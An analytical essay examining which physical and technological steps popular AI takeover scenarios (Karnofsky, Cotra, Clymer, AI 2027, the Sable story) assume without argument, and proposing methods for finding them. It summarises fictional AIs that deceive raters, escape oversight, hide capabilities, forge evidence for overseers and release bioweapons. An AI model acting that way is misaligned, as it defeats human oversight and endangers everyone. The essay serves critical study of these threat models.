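# Handwaving in AI Takeover Scenarios: Technological Steps Assumed Without Argument

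## What is a takeover scenario, and when does it skip a step?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive. A takeover scenario describes one way this could happen. Critics often complain that these scenarios cover the AI in detail while it is still software on a server, but explain little about the laboratories, factories, power stations and armies it would have to use or overcome. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what a scenario leaves out, which three more terms help to identify.

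Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition affects whether a scenario skips a step. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a system that quickly learns to far outperform an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks and would also have considerable capacity to act in the physical world. Under that definition, a scenario that starts with a superintelligence assumes that part of the engineering is already done. Limiting the term to intellectual work is clearer, because the AI then still has to get hands, laboratories and supply lines.

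A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. It need not hate anyone. *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026) retells a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, instructed to maximise paperclip output, decides to turn all the matter on the planet, including people, into paperclips.

Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough that no one can stop its holder from doing as it wishes. The advantage depends on what everyone else can do, so an AI with very powerful weapons would lack it if a rival AI could match them. An AI with fairly ordinary means might have it if nobody else organised a response.

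### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both statements, along with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. TechSpot also reported, though much of the coverage did not, that Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low and worries about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems start improving themselves.

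The claims themselves were old. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traced them to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The audience was new. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, and many of the people who read it wanted to know how the thing would happen. "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" asked Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Rob Archer, who writes a newsletter, put nearly the same words into a title, *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (2026). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, took up the question in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*

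Axios explained that a rogue AI could in theory escape oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and then develop biological or chemical weapons for someone else to use, or cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack. Shulman, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, said more specifically that researchers have imagined an AI that secretly spreads a bioweapon and later triggers it with a chemical spray, or one that manipulates two nuclear-armed states into war. Each scenario takes up about a clause, with no explanation of who makes the weapon, in what quantity, or why nobody notices.

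Not everyone who called the warnings vague was asking for a mechanism. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon offered no proof and no specific examples, but Forlini wanted evidence of how the companies had behaved and proposals that regulators could act on. A leaked memo showing recklessness at a laboratory would have answered that objection without explaining how a takeover would physically happen.

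Requests for the physical story go back further. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* described an earlier public warning as vague because it gave no details of how an AI apocalypse could happen. The best-known request is in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a blog post from the spring of 2023 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He wrote that the causal story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of all carbon-based life had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could complete it in his imagination, but he could just as well complete a story in which GPT-5 saves the world.

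Of Aaronson's two objections, the one about imagination is harder to answer. Even if a writer fills every gap in a scenario, the reader still needs some reason to think that version likelier than one that ends well. Aaronson did not conclude that the danger was absurd, though. He found Yudkowsky's position consistent, said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause, and acknowledged that he might be making the greatest mistake of his life.

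### Takeover and extinction

Coxon and Hubinger were talking about everyone dying. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, makes a weaker claim in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that "if that happens then most people could die." He treats the deaths as a possible result of losing control, and he refers to most people rather than everyone.

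The estimates that circulated in the same week mix these events. Axios set Hubinger's 10% beside an estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes short of extinction, and only Hubinger's had a deadline. Which missing steps would lower an estimate depends on the outcome it describes.

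The two outcomes require different things of an AI. To take over, it has to escape human oversight, secure computers and electricity, defeat or win over anyone who might resist, and keep control permanently. It does not have to kill anyone in particular. Shulman mentions futures in which people gradually hand over control until they can no longer direct their own affairs, or in which AI systems keep humans much as humans keep pets. Both count as takeovers even though billions of people survive.

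Human extinction requires a way to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in sealed bunkers, but no AI has to end up in charge or even still be running afterwards. In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an obedient superintelligence to design a lethal virus. If that worked, humanity would die out without having lost control of an AI in the usual sense. The task is hardest for an AI that must keep running afterwards, because it also has to replace the people who operate its power stations and chip factories.

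So a scenario can be convincing up to the takeover but give little argument for how extinction would follow. Writing in September 2026 about how an AI might start a nuclear war, the blogger Sean Goedecke grants the common assumption that a tiny human population would survive, then adds that "a determined AI could surely find some way to mop up the stragglers." The word "surely" replaces an explanation of how the AI would find and kill scattered survivors across a ruined planet, presumably with whatever machinery still worked after the war. A reader who cares only about takeover can ignore this gap, but the case for extinction depends on the missing step.

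Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described in Scientific American in 2025 how a RAND team used the stricter standard. The team counted only complete human extinction, not the collapse of society.

### Scenarios, forecasts and arguments

Hubinger's statement is a forecast. It gives a probability for an outcome and a date but no mechanism, and in ten years anyone will be able to check whether the outcome occurred. A scenario describes a mechanism, usually without giving a probability. People easily confuse the two, and the standard example is *AI 2027*, a takeover scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Shulman calls it "a scenario forecasting" that superintelligent systems would sideline humanity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which reports that Coxon admires it, classifies it as speculative fiction.

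How much a skipped step matters depends on whether a scenario is presented as a forecast or an illustration. A forecast of particular events is incomplete wherever it skips one, but the writer of an illustration can reply that the details were never the point. Nielsen says explicitly that the scenario of the cultist and the virus is meant to bring out the patterns of argument and counter-argument, not to convince anyone. That is a respectable use of a story, but readers may mistake the illustration for evidence. Nielsen, who finds the case for deep concern compelling, also warns that writing on the subject may "confuse narratively plausible fiction with fact".

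An argument is a third thing, with premises and a conclusion and no plot. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives one in four sentences. Humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously. They will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Developers will build or select such systems to be highly competent, "and so gain the power to achieve their goals". Therefore AIs will mostly control the future. There are no dates here, no laboratories and no viruses, so there is no story with holes in it. An argument can skip a step all the same. In this one the whole passage from competence to power rests on the words "and so", which is where a scenario would have to put its factories and armies. (The conclusion, incidentally, is control of the future by AIs. Extinction would take a further premise.)

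Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the difference between argument and scenario, holding that someone can be confident of the outcome without knowing the path to it. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not argue that a superintelligence will follow a specific set of steps in outwitting and killing people, as Steven Adler points out in his review. The book tells an illustrative story about an AI named Sable, but Yudkowsky and Soares class the exact route as a "hard call", a prediction so sensitive to small changes that nobody could make it in advance.

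Whether an AI would try to take over is a separate question from whether it could. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, discusses why AI systems might end up directed against people. An earlier post covers whether they could defeat all of humanity if they were. The RAND team asked only whether an AI could succeed. A missing engineering step is a gap in the argument that an AI could succeed. Even a perfect account of how training produces bad goals wouldn't fill that gap, and the gap is no evidence that the goals would be good.

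### Four kinds of skipped step

A skipped step is something a scenario needs to reach its outcome but neither describes nor argues for. A step can be badly argued without being skipped. In Nielsen's scenario, for example, a cultist wants a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Nielsen asks whether such a virus could exist, concedes that no one knows for sure, and argues that it might, because nature already has viruses with each of these traits separately. Readers may find this argument weak, but they can see the step and dispute it.

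Handwaving is treating a skipped step as if it were easy, usually by appeal to the AI's intelligence. Walsh's article for the Australian Human Rights Institute sorts the popular scenarios from vaguest to most precise, and the vaguest is pure handwaving. According to that scenario, people can no more imagine what a superintelligence would do to them than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. That may be true, but the same argument applies equally to any step, including impossible ones, so it cannot help anyone tell which steps an AI could manage.

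Some skipped steps are routine, and a writer leaves them out for brevity. For example, a writer might have an AI with money rent servers without describing the contract. Thousands of firms rent servers every day, and a scenario that spelled out every such step would be unreadable.

Others assume that a known process will run at far greater speed or scale, as when robot factories that would take years to build go up in a few weeks. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Coxon's prediction of systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight". "Any field" includes biology and metallurgy, where somebody has to grow the cells or heat the sample. The prediction is less far-fetched than it sounds for fields like mathematics, where a proof requires no physical work and where, Walsh notes, AI recently solved one of the seven most famous open problems.

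A scenario may also rely on a technology that physics allows but no one has built. The usual example is an AI that releases self-copying machines assembled molecule by molecule. If a scenario assumes that factories are built unusually fast, readers can compare the assumed speed with records of past construction. No such records exist for a machine that has never been built, so any figure for its lead time (the time between deciding to build something and having it work at the needed scale) is a guess.

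The last kind of assumption is that other people and other AIs do nothing. Walsh objects to the paperclip story, in which the machine covers the planet with factories and meets no resistance, because real factories need planning permission and opponents would go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. This objection is a little too optimistic, since it pictures an AI that works in the open and applies for permits. In Nielsen's stronger version, governments can control the equipment that makes biological material, screen orders for dangerous sequences, deploy the police and intelligence services, and use superintelligent AI of their own. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response of all, but replies that it assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Either side might be right, but a scenario in which nobody tries to stop the AI doesn't address the question.

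Skipping a step noticeably affects an estimate of risk only when it involves assumed speed or scale, unbuilt technology or assumed inaction. Suppose someone gives a particular route (one chain of steps to takeover or extinction) a 20% chance, then notices a step that the estimate ignored. If the step is routine work that would succeed 99 times in 100 once everything before it was in place, the chance falls to 19.8%, a negligible change. If the step has an even chance, the estimate falls to 10%. If it depends on a machine that no one has built, the right multiplier may be anything from close to zero to close to one, so the estimate should be a wide range. These figures apply to one route only; an AI that fails at one might succeed by another. The time a step takes also matters. If a step works but takes five years instead of five weeks, people have five years to notice, which lowers the odds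 of every later step that depends on their not noticing.

The same step can be routine at one point in a scenario and need an argument at another. Renting a warehouse is routine for a company with a bank account, but if an AI rents one while several governments are hunting it, the scenario assumes that none of them is watching the property market.

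## What do the best-known scenarios explain, and what do they pass over?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers", abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Karnofsky lists them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The AI does research to build a better version of itself, hacks software around the world, manipulates people, makes a lot of money, and plans well enough that nobody detects an attempt in time to stop it. It also develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build and can still overpower human armies. An AI could do nearly everything on that list from a server, except produce the weapons. The list assumes they would be quick and cheap to build, the hardest properties to achieve, without explaining how.

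### Karnofsky and Cotra, 2022

Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous without superpowers. In a 2022 essay, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many of them there would be. Using estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever owned the training computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, over a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces, including reserves.

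These copies have no bodies, and humans could switch off their servers, so much of the scenario is about how they get what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without interference. The AIs behave well while companies install them throughout the economy, and meanwhile they look for a site. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting one for them, or secretly use a company's server farm while making it look busy with the company's work. If AIs already operate a country's drones, they could use them to defend some territory. From the headquarters they earn money, buy more computers, build factories and robots, and eventually attack together with AIs elsewhere.

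Karnofsky gives reasons for the early steps. Customers rent servers from Amazon without showing up in person, and an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer. Authorities would have trouble spotting a headquarters that officially belonged to a human. For the later steps, he suggests overwhelming amounts of military equipment, control of everyone else's computers, bioweapons, or some combination. He doesn't say how long any of these would take or what the factories would need.

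He calls the appendix containing most of this "necessarily speculative" and presents it as a set of examples. He argues mainly by analogy. People would worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet, so they should worry about AIs in the same position. The analogy is a decent reason to worry, but it doesn't show how fast such a population could arm itself.

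Cotra published her own story, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, on the same site that year. In it, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, largely by having people rate its work on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns to look honest and safe, because raters reward that, and to deceive them whenever deception earns a higher score. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. Decades of innovation happen in months, and the people at Magma lose track of what the copies are doing. At some point the copies can get more of what they want by seizing control than by pleasing people.

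Cotra explains the research speed-up carefully. Each copy of the AI reads and writes many times faster than a person, and its work leads to more or better copies through more efficient chips, profits that buy hardware, and improvements to the AI's own software. Cotra explains the physical work less clearly. Magma's data centre sends out chip and robot designs and orders for DNA and chemicals, and the outside world presumably builds the designs and fills the orders. Decades of innovation can fit into months only if this happens quickly enough.

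Cotra explains the seizure of power even less. She writes that as Alex's technological lead grows, it would "eventually become feasible" to take a data centre by force and defend it, or to hold hostage the people who set its rewards. She stipulates that Magma keeps improving its models past the point at which they could defeat all of humanity, and argues that such models would probably try. Citing the story as an account of how an AI would win therefore goes beyond its purpose. She also says that the story "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass", and that she expects slower progress with more division of labour between models.

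### Clymer's two years

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, spells out the part that Cotra stipulates. Its AI, U3, takes over the computers of the company that made it and lets foreign intelligence services obtain copies of it. U3 earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams, and uses it to fund ordinary-looking biotech start-ups with human staff. Their laboratories produce mirror life, which is made of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. People and animals would have no immunity to these organisms.

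U3 then uses forged intelligence to provoke a war between the United States and China. After the two countries have used most of their long-range missiles, it releases its pathogens and starts rebuilding industry from hidden bases. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive. U3 eventually houses the survivors in glass domes.

Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare, a sample from the most devastating futures he finds plausible, and "not a prediction". Halfway through, he interrupts it to complain that it is hard to write. He was 22 and had not studied biology in earnest since high school. He was tempted to stop there, because an AI so far ahead would obviously win, but he didn't want to rely on a "superintelligence of the gaps", a phrase that describes handwaving well. He then partly takes this back by telling readers who object that the experiments would take too long to remember the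 difference between a Sunday-afternoon blogger and a nation of AI chips.

Even so, Clymer describes the human labour in detail. Lab workers in their twenties take orders through earbuds and wear headsets that film everything they see, so that U3 can direct their hands. They believe they are trying to cure Alzheimer's disease. After the outbreak, members of criminal groups and cults staff the bases, protected by U3's vaccines or by hazmat suits it posted to them. Robots do not outnumber human labourers until 2031, so U3 still depends on people for more than four years after wrecking the economy.

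Clymer also acknowledges that many experiments take days, however fast U3 thinks. In his scenario, U3 gets around this bottleneck with simulation. It trains neural networks on detailed calculations of small molecular systems, works up to larger ones, and does much of its testing on computers. This is an argument that a biologist could dispute, but Clymer only asserts the outcome. U3 has one critical component after three months and another a month later, for organisms that researchers in 2024 thought were at least a decade away.

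The story offers even less support for the bases. U3 has built them on every major continent and stocked them with excavators, concrete mixers, manufacturing machines and weapons, under canopies that make them harder to see from space. Someone had to sell and deliver this equipment during a confrontation between two superpowers with excellent intelligence services, and the story doesn't explain why nobody asked about it.

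The dates are inconsistent too. The war begins in July 2026, but the outbreak, supposedly two weeks later, is in June. This hardly matters in a short story, but it makes Clymer's dates a poor guide to how quickly an AI could go from a laboratory to a pandemic.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for *AI 2027*, calling it their "best guess" and giving "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The title refers to the year they thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive, although their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They warn that the forecast is much less well grounded after the end of 2026, when nearly all of the physical action takes place.

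In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs that automate its own research. By autumn 2027 there are signs that the latest, Agent-4, is working against the company, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and soon becomes indispensable to the US government. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart persuade their governments to speed up an arms race. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and officials waive the rules, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

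The two AIs then negotiate a peace in 2029 that replaces them with a joint successor, which secretly serves them both. In mid-2030, when its factories have run out of other places to expand, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. (There is a second ending, in which the committee votes to slow down and humans stay in charge.)

AI 2027 is deliberately concrete. It says much of the project's value would have been lost if it had only claimed that the system's intelligence "would let it find a way to victory". Its best decision was to make the AI's factories something people want. Clymer's AI has to hide its bases from satellites, whereas Agent-5 gets trillions of dollars from Wall Street and attracts workers with high salaries, then instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Agent-5 doesn't need hypnotic powers of persuasion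 either. According to AI 2027, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

*AI 2027* gives reasons in its endnotes for the speed of the build-up and acknowledges where it is guessing. The precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The scenario has the conversion go about five times faster, which the endnotes treat as a reasonable guess if a million superintelligences are directing it, with the caveat "very uncertain". *AI 2027* also cites, as support, a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. The endnotes take this "with a massive grain of salt" and say that the projected growth would otherwise have been much faster.

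To estimate the growth that follows, they calculate how long a factory takes to produce its own weight in goods. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the plant's weight by scaling up the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons, to the plant's floor area. This gives roughly 600,000 tons, which is probably too high because a skyscraper needs stronger supports. A car factory therefore makes more than twice its own weight in a year, and they suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than one. The arithmetic is fine, but a car factory only assembles parts. The steel, batteries and chips come from other plants, and the estimate leaves out the weight of those plants and the time to build them.

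Raw materials get even less argument. AI 2027 suggests that the robot economy wouldn't run out, because it could start with human mines, and by the time it outgrew them, superintelligences would have found new deposits and better ways to process ore. It asks the reader to "imagine" robots strip-mining the seabed. It doesn't explain who designed, powered or tested the insect-sized drones of 2029, which can poison soldiers before anyone notices, and it gives the biological weapons of 2030 a single sentence.

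How much these gaps matter depends on when humans lose control. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of keeping it, and the economic zones, robots and drones all come later. On that reading, the takeover depends on misplaced trust, and a weak step in 2030 damages only the case for extinction. But according to an endnote about the same period, humans still lead in physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons, and might be able to stop Agent-5 permanently, which is why it avoids an open coup. If so, the takeover becomes irreversible only once the robots exist, and the argument for takeover also depends on the factories.

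Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in its final style, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why it contains no earlier AI-assisted pandemic. He expects AIs to master hacking before bioweapons, which would force governments to face the security problem early. They might then have some regulation in place by the time AIs mastered bioweapons. This is a reasonable argument about terrorists, but the government in the story trusts Agent-5 completely and would hardly be regulating it. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, doubts the final attack because a world that had already cured cancer and ageing would probably have wearable devices that protect people from infections.

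Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story, so it is not surprising that his story and theirs both include an engineered pandemic and an AI that plays the United States and China against each other. The resemblance shouldn't make either plot seem more likely.

The four stories differ a good deal in who does the physical work.

| Scenario | Source of new technology | Source of physical labour | Means of defeating humans | Length of the physical part |
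|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | Research by hundreds of millions of human-level copies | Human allies, unwitting manufacturers, robots | Mass-produced weapons, hacked computer systems, bioweapons, or a mixture | Not given |
| Cotra | Research by up to millions of copies of Alex | Outside firms filling its orders, by implication | Seizing data centres by force, or taking hostages | A few years at most |
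| Clymer | Automated experiments and molecular simulation | Unwitting lab staff, then recruits, then robots | A war started by forgery, then a pandemic | Under a year to the collapse, about five to a mostly robotic workforce |
| *AI 2027* | Research by Agent-5 and its successor | Paid human workers, then robots | Political influence, then bioweapons and drones | About two years |

### The Sable story

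Yudkowsky and Soares tell their illustrative story in the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They write that there are many ways the future could go and that "they all lead to the same place" if such a story is allowed to begin. The story is therefore meant to do less than *AI 2027*. It only has to show the reader one way a takeover could happen, and even an unlikely route could do that, provided each step was possible.

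In the Sable scenario, a company called Galvanic gives its new AI, Sable, a large set of mathematics problems and leaves it running for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book's scenario with AI in Context's video version, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that one of Galvanic's safeguards against escape fails to recognise. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention.

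Galvanic plans to release a smaller model based on Sable, but Sable's copies break into the company's systems and replace that model with one they prefer. Sable also experiments with narrow, obedient versions of itself, including one that specialises in biomedicine. Eventually, a global pandemic comes in several waves.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2025) finds some of this plausible but objects to two parts of the plot. The first is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go rapidly and sharply from below human level to far above it at nearly all intellectual work. She thinks the Sable chapters depend on this idea, yet the book gives it two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. The second is the "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", which she calls a Yudkowsky classic.

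She thinks such details matter because different takeover stories call for different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. In her view, that proposal makes sense only if the danger is a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that can improve itself without much more hardware.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that he does not believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Max Harms argues this at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to Harms, the AIs in the Sable story cannot improve themselves much and become vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power, because the story is meant to show that the argument does not require an intelligence explosion. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman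 AIs, rather than a single one, waiting for the right moment.

Harms seems to be right about self-improvement, but the story still has a sudden jump in ability. A new training method makes Sable work better the more chips it runs on, and nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what it will be able to do. A sceptic could accept everything Harms says and still ask why one training run should produce so much at once. Harms's reply does weaken the complaint about the molecular machines. If designing them takes a vast superintelligence, they can only come after humans have lost power, so the defeat itself has to depend on something more ordinary, such as the pandemic.

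The two also disagree about what *AI 2027* shows. Collier cites it as a relatively extreme view in which several competing AIs still gain power over years, giving humans plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replies that the competition in that story matters mainly because it makes the race worse, and that people can notice a danger without stopping. His second point fits the plot, in which OpenBrain catches Agent-4 and then carries on. But a weaker form of Collier's point survives, because the 6–4 vote to carry on could easily have gone the other way, as it does in the scenario's second ending.

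AI in Context, the video series of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, removed the jump in its 40-minute film of the story. The film's Sable reasons in words instead of raw numbers, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. It also adjusts its own internal settings directly, whereas the book's Sable steers Galvanic's training process by thinking certain thoughts over and over. AI in Context says it made most of the changes to keep the story simple and close to current AI systems, not to criticise the book's realism. It wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough, without a major breakthrough in how AI systems are built.

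The film's makers wanted to bring the published plot closer to the real world, and all eight of the changes they list concern how Sable thinks, remembers, trains or copies itself. The only physical change they mention is cutting the pandemic's several waves, which they did to save time. The reading list that accompanies the film has the same emphasis. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* has a section on how realistic the Sable story is, with sources on seven topics, including self-improvement, resistance to shutdown and AIs that notice when someone is testing them. Only one of the seven, on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, is about something that has to happen outside a computer.

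## How can a reader find the steps a scenario leaves out?

To list everything a scenario's ending requires, a reader has to start at the end and work back. Gaps are hard to spot in a story told forwards, because each event only has to follow from the one before it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* that way, one period at a time, asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then scrapping the draft and starting again. This method keeps a plot coherent, but it doesn't require a writer to list everything the ending depends on.

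Engineers, military planners and intelligence analysts all have ways of finding hidden assumptions in their own work. A procedure for takeover scenarios can borrow from each of them:

1. State the outcome and list what must exist just before it.
2. For each item, ask what materials, energy, machines, labour and time it needs.
3. Grade it: people do it today, people do it on a smaller scale, physics allows it but nobody has built it, or nobody knows.
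4. Compare the scenario's dates with known lead times.
5. Ask who would notice, and what they would do.
6. Remove the step and see whether the outcome survives.
7. Name something observable that would show the step is near.

### Working back from the outcome

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, an exposure (the value of what could be lost) and the exposure's vulnerability to the hazard. In the warnings of September 2026, the exposure is at most every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. The hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers too imprecise a word for a discussion of extinction. The complaint is fair, because software on a server cannot kill anyone at a distance unless something else reaches them, such as a pathogen, a drone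 or a power cut. A reader can start looking for the missing steps by naming that thing.

Engineers organise this kind of search with a fault tree. They write the failure at the top, list its immediate causes below it, and break down each cause the same way until the events are simple enough to assess. An "and" in the tree means that all the causes below it must happen, and an "or" means that any one of them is enough. In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by a self-improving superintelligence, and marked where people could intervene. A takeover route that requires both a factory and a power station fails if the AI can't get the power station, but a route that requires either a factory or a willing contractor fails only if the AI can get neither.

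Asking about all five inputs for every item is tedious, but it turns up steps that a summary leaves out. A solar farm built by robots, for example, has free sunlight and robot labour, but it also needs panels, frames, cables and transformers that someone has already made, and a way to get them to the site.

Readers can sometimes find a missing step in a conditional clause. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander considers the gap between human-level AI and an AI that could fit a century of technological progress into a year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". The condition is sensible in a definition of an ability, but a writer who put such an AI into a scenario would still have to explain who gave it the labs and whether there were enough of them.

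### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Working backwards is better at finding missing objects than missing beliefs, such as the belief that a weapon will work. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method for finding such beliefs. They developed it at RAND for the US Army after the Cold War ended, when planning for a single most likely future no longer made much sense.

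They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, and they call it important if its negation would significantly change the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and spent a great deal preparing to do so. That assumption wasn't important in this unusual sense, because the plan would stay the same even if the Army had to fight alone on some occasion. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

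Dewar and colleagues at RAND found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they printed, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important. Presumably planners write down what they have already argued about. To find the implicit assumptions, the team looked for things the plan relied on, worked out how the plan would suffer without them, and noted where the documents never discussed that possibility. Readers can do the same with a takeover scenario by asking what the AI would do if a step failed. If the answer isn't in the scenario, the writer probably took success for granted.

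The AI might still succeed if one of the scenario's assumptions fails. Dewar and colleagues recommend "hedging actions", which prepare an organisation for the failure of an assumption, and a capable AI would presumably take some too. The reader therefore has to ask whether the AI could do the same job another way.

Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions that most need attention as "load-bearing", meaning the plan depends on them, and "vulnerable", meaning some plausible event could break them. Vulnerability depends on the deadline, because any assumption might fail given enough time. Obstacles to a takeover depend on the deadline too. Given a century, an AI might get around almost any shortage of factories, so objections about logistics are mostly about how soon a takeover could happen.

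Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise, called a key assumptions check, in which they write down and question the assumptions behind their judgements. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques to help analysts deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and with "the inherent limitations of the human mind". The check could also help sceptics of AI takeover, who may be assuming that governments would shut down a very profitable system because it frightened people.

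### Grades, dates and witnesses

NASA's technology readiness levels are the best-known scale for grading technology. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle, and at level 9, the technology has worked on a real mission. The four grades in the procedure are coarser, but unlike readiness levels, they account for how many copies are needed. A spacecraft part can reach level 9 with one working copy, whereas an AI planning a takeover might need ten million robots.

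Alexander's prediction about hacking and bioweapons relied on a rough grading of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten, he says he expects hacking first partly because it doesn't require laboratory supplies.

Even a routine step can come too late. In August 2026 Elon Musk wrote that about 15 gigawatts of AI computing hardware made in 2027 could not be turned on that year, because companies would also have to build transformers, wiring, cooling and networks for it. Musk called this a "consensus estimate" without saying whose it was, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). The figure is therefore uncertain, but it is large compared with the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide in 2026 in the scenario *AI 2027*. Everything on Musk's list is ordinary industrial equipment, but the chips could not run until the last item arrived. An AI might shorten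 the delay by designing a simpler transformer or finding spare ones, but a writer who relies on this should explain how.

Most physical steps in a takeover scenario have witnesses, such as the people who sell the equipment or live near the factories. A writer can account for these witnesses but forget to address whether they could stop those steps.

The last item in the procedure comes from Dewar and colleagues, who use "signpost" for an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They write that the hard part is making sure the signal is unambiguous and isn't the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. That warning fits misaligned AI well, as with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which knows what evidence would make its overseers trust it and arranges for them to see it. Good signposts are therefore physically large, like a copper mine, which would be much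 harder for an AI to hide than a safety report would be to forge.

### Why concrete scenarios help

These methods don't work on a scenario that is only one vague sentence long, which is a good reason to write longer ones. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write in *AI 2027* that "painting the whole picture" made them notice questions they hadn't considered and sometimes change their minds about how likely something was. They compare this to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Specific predictions also let people check years later who was right.

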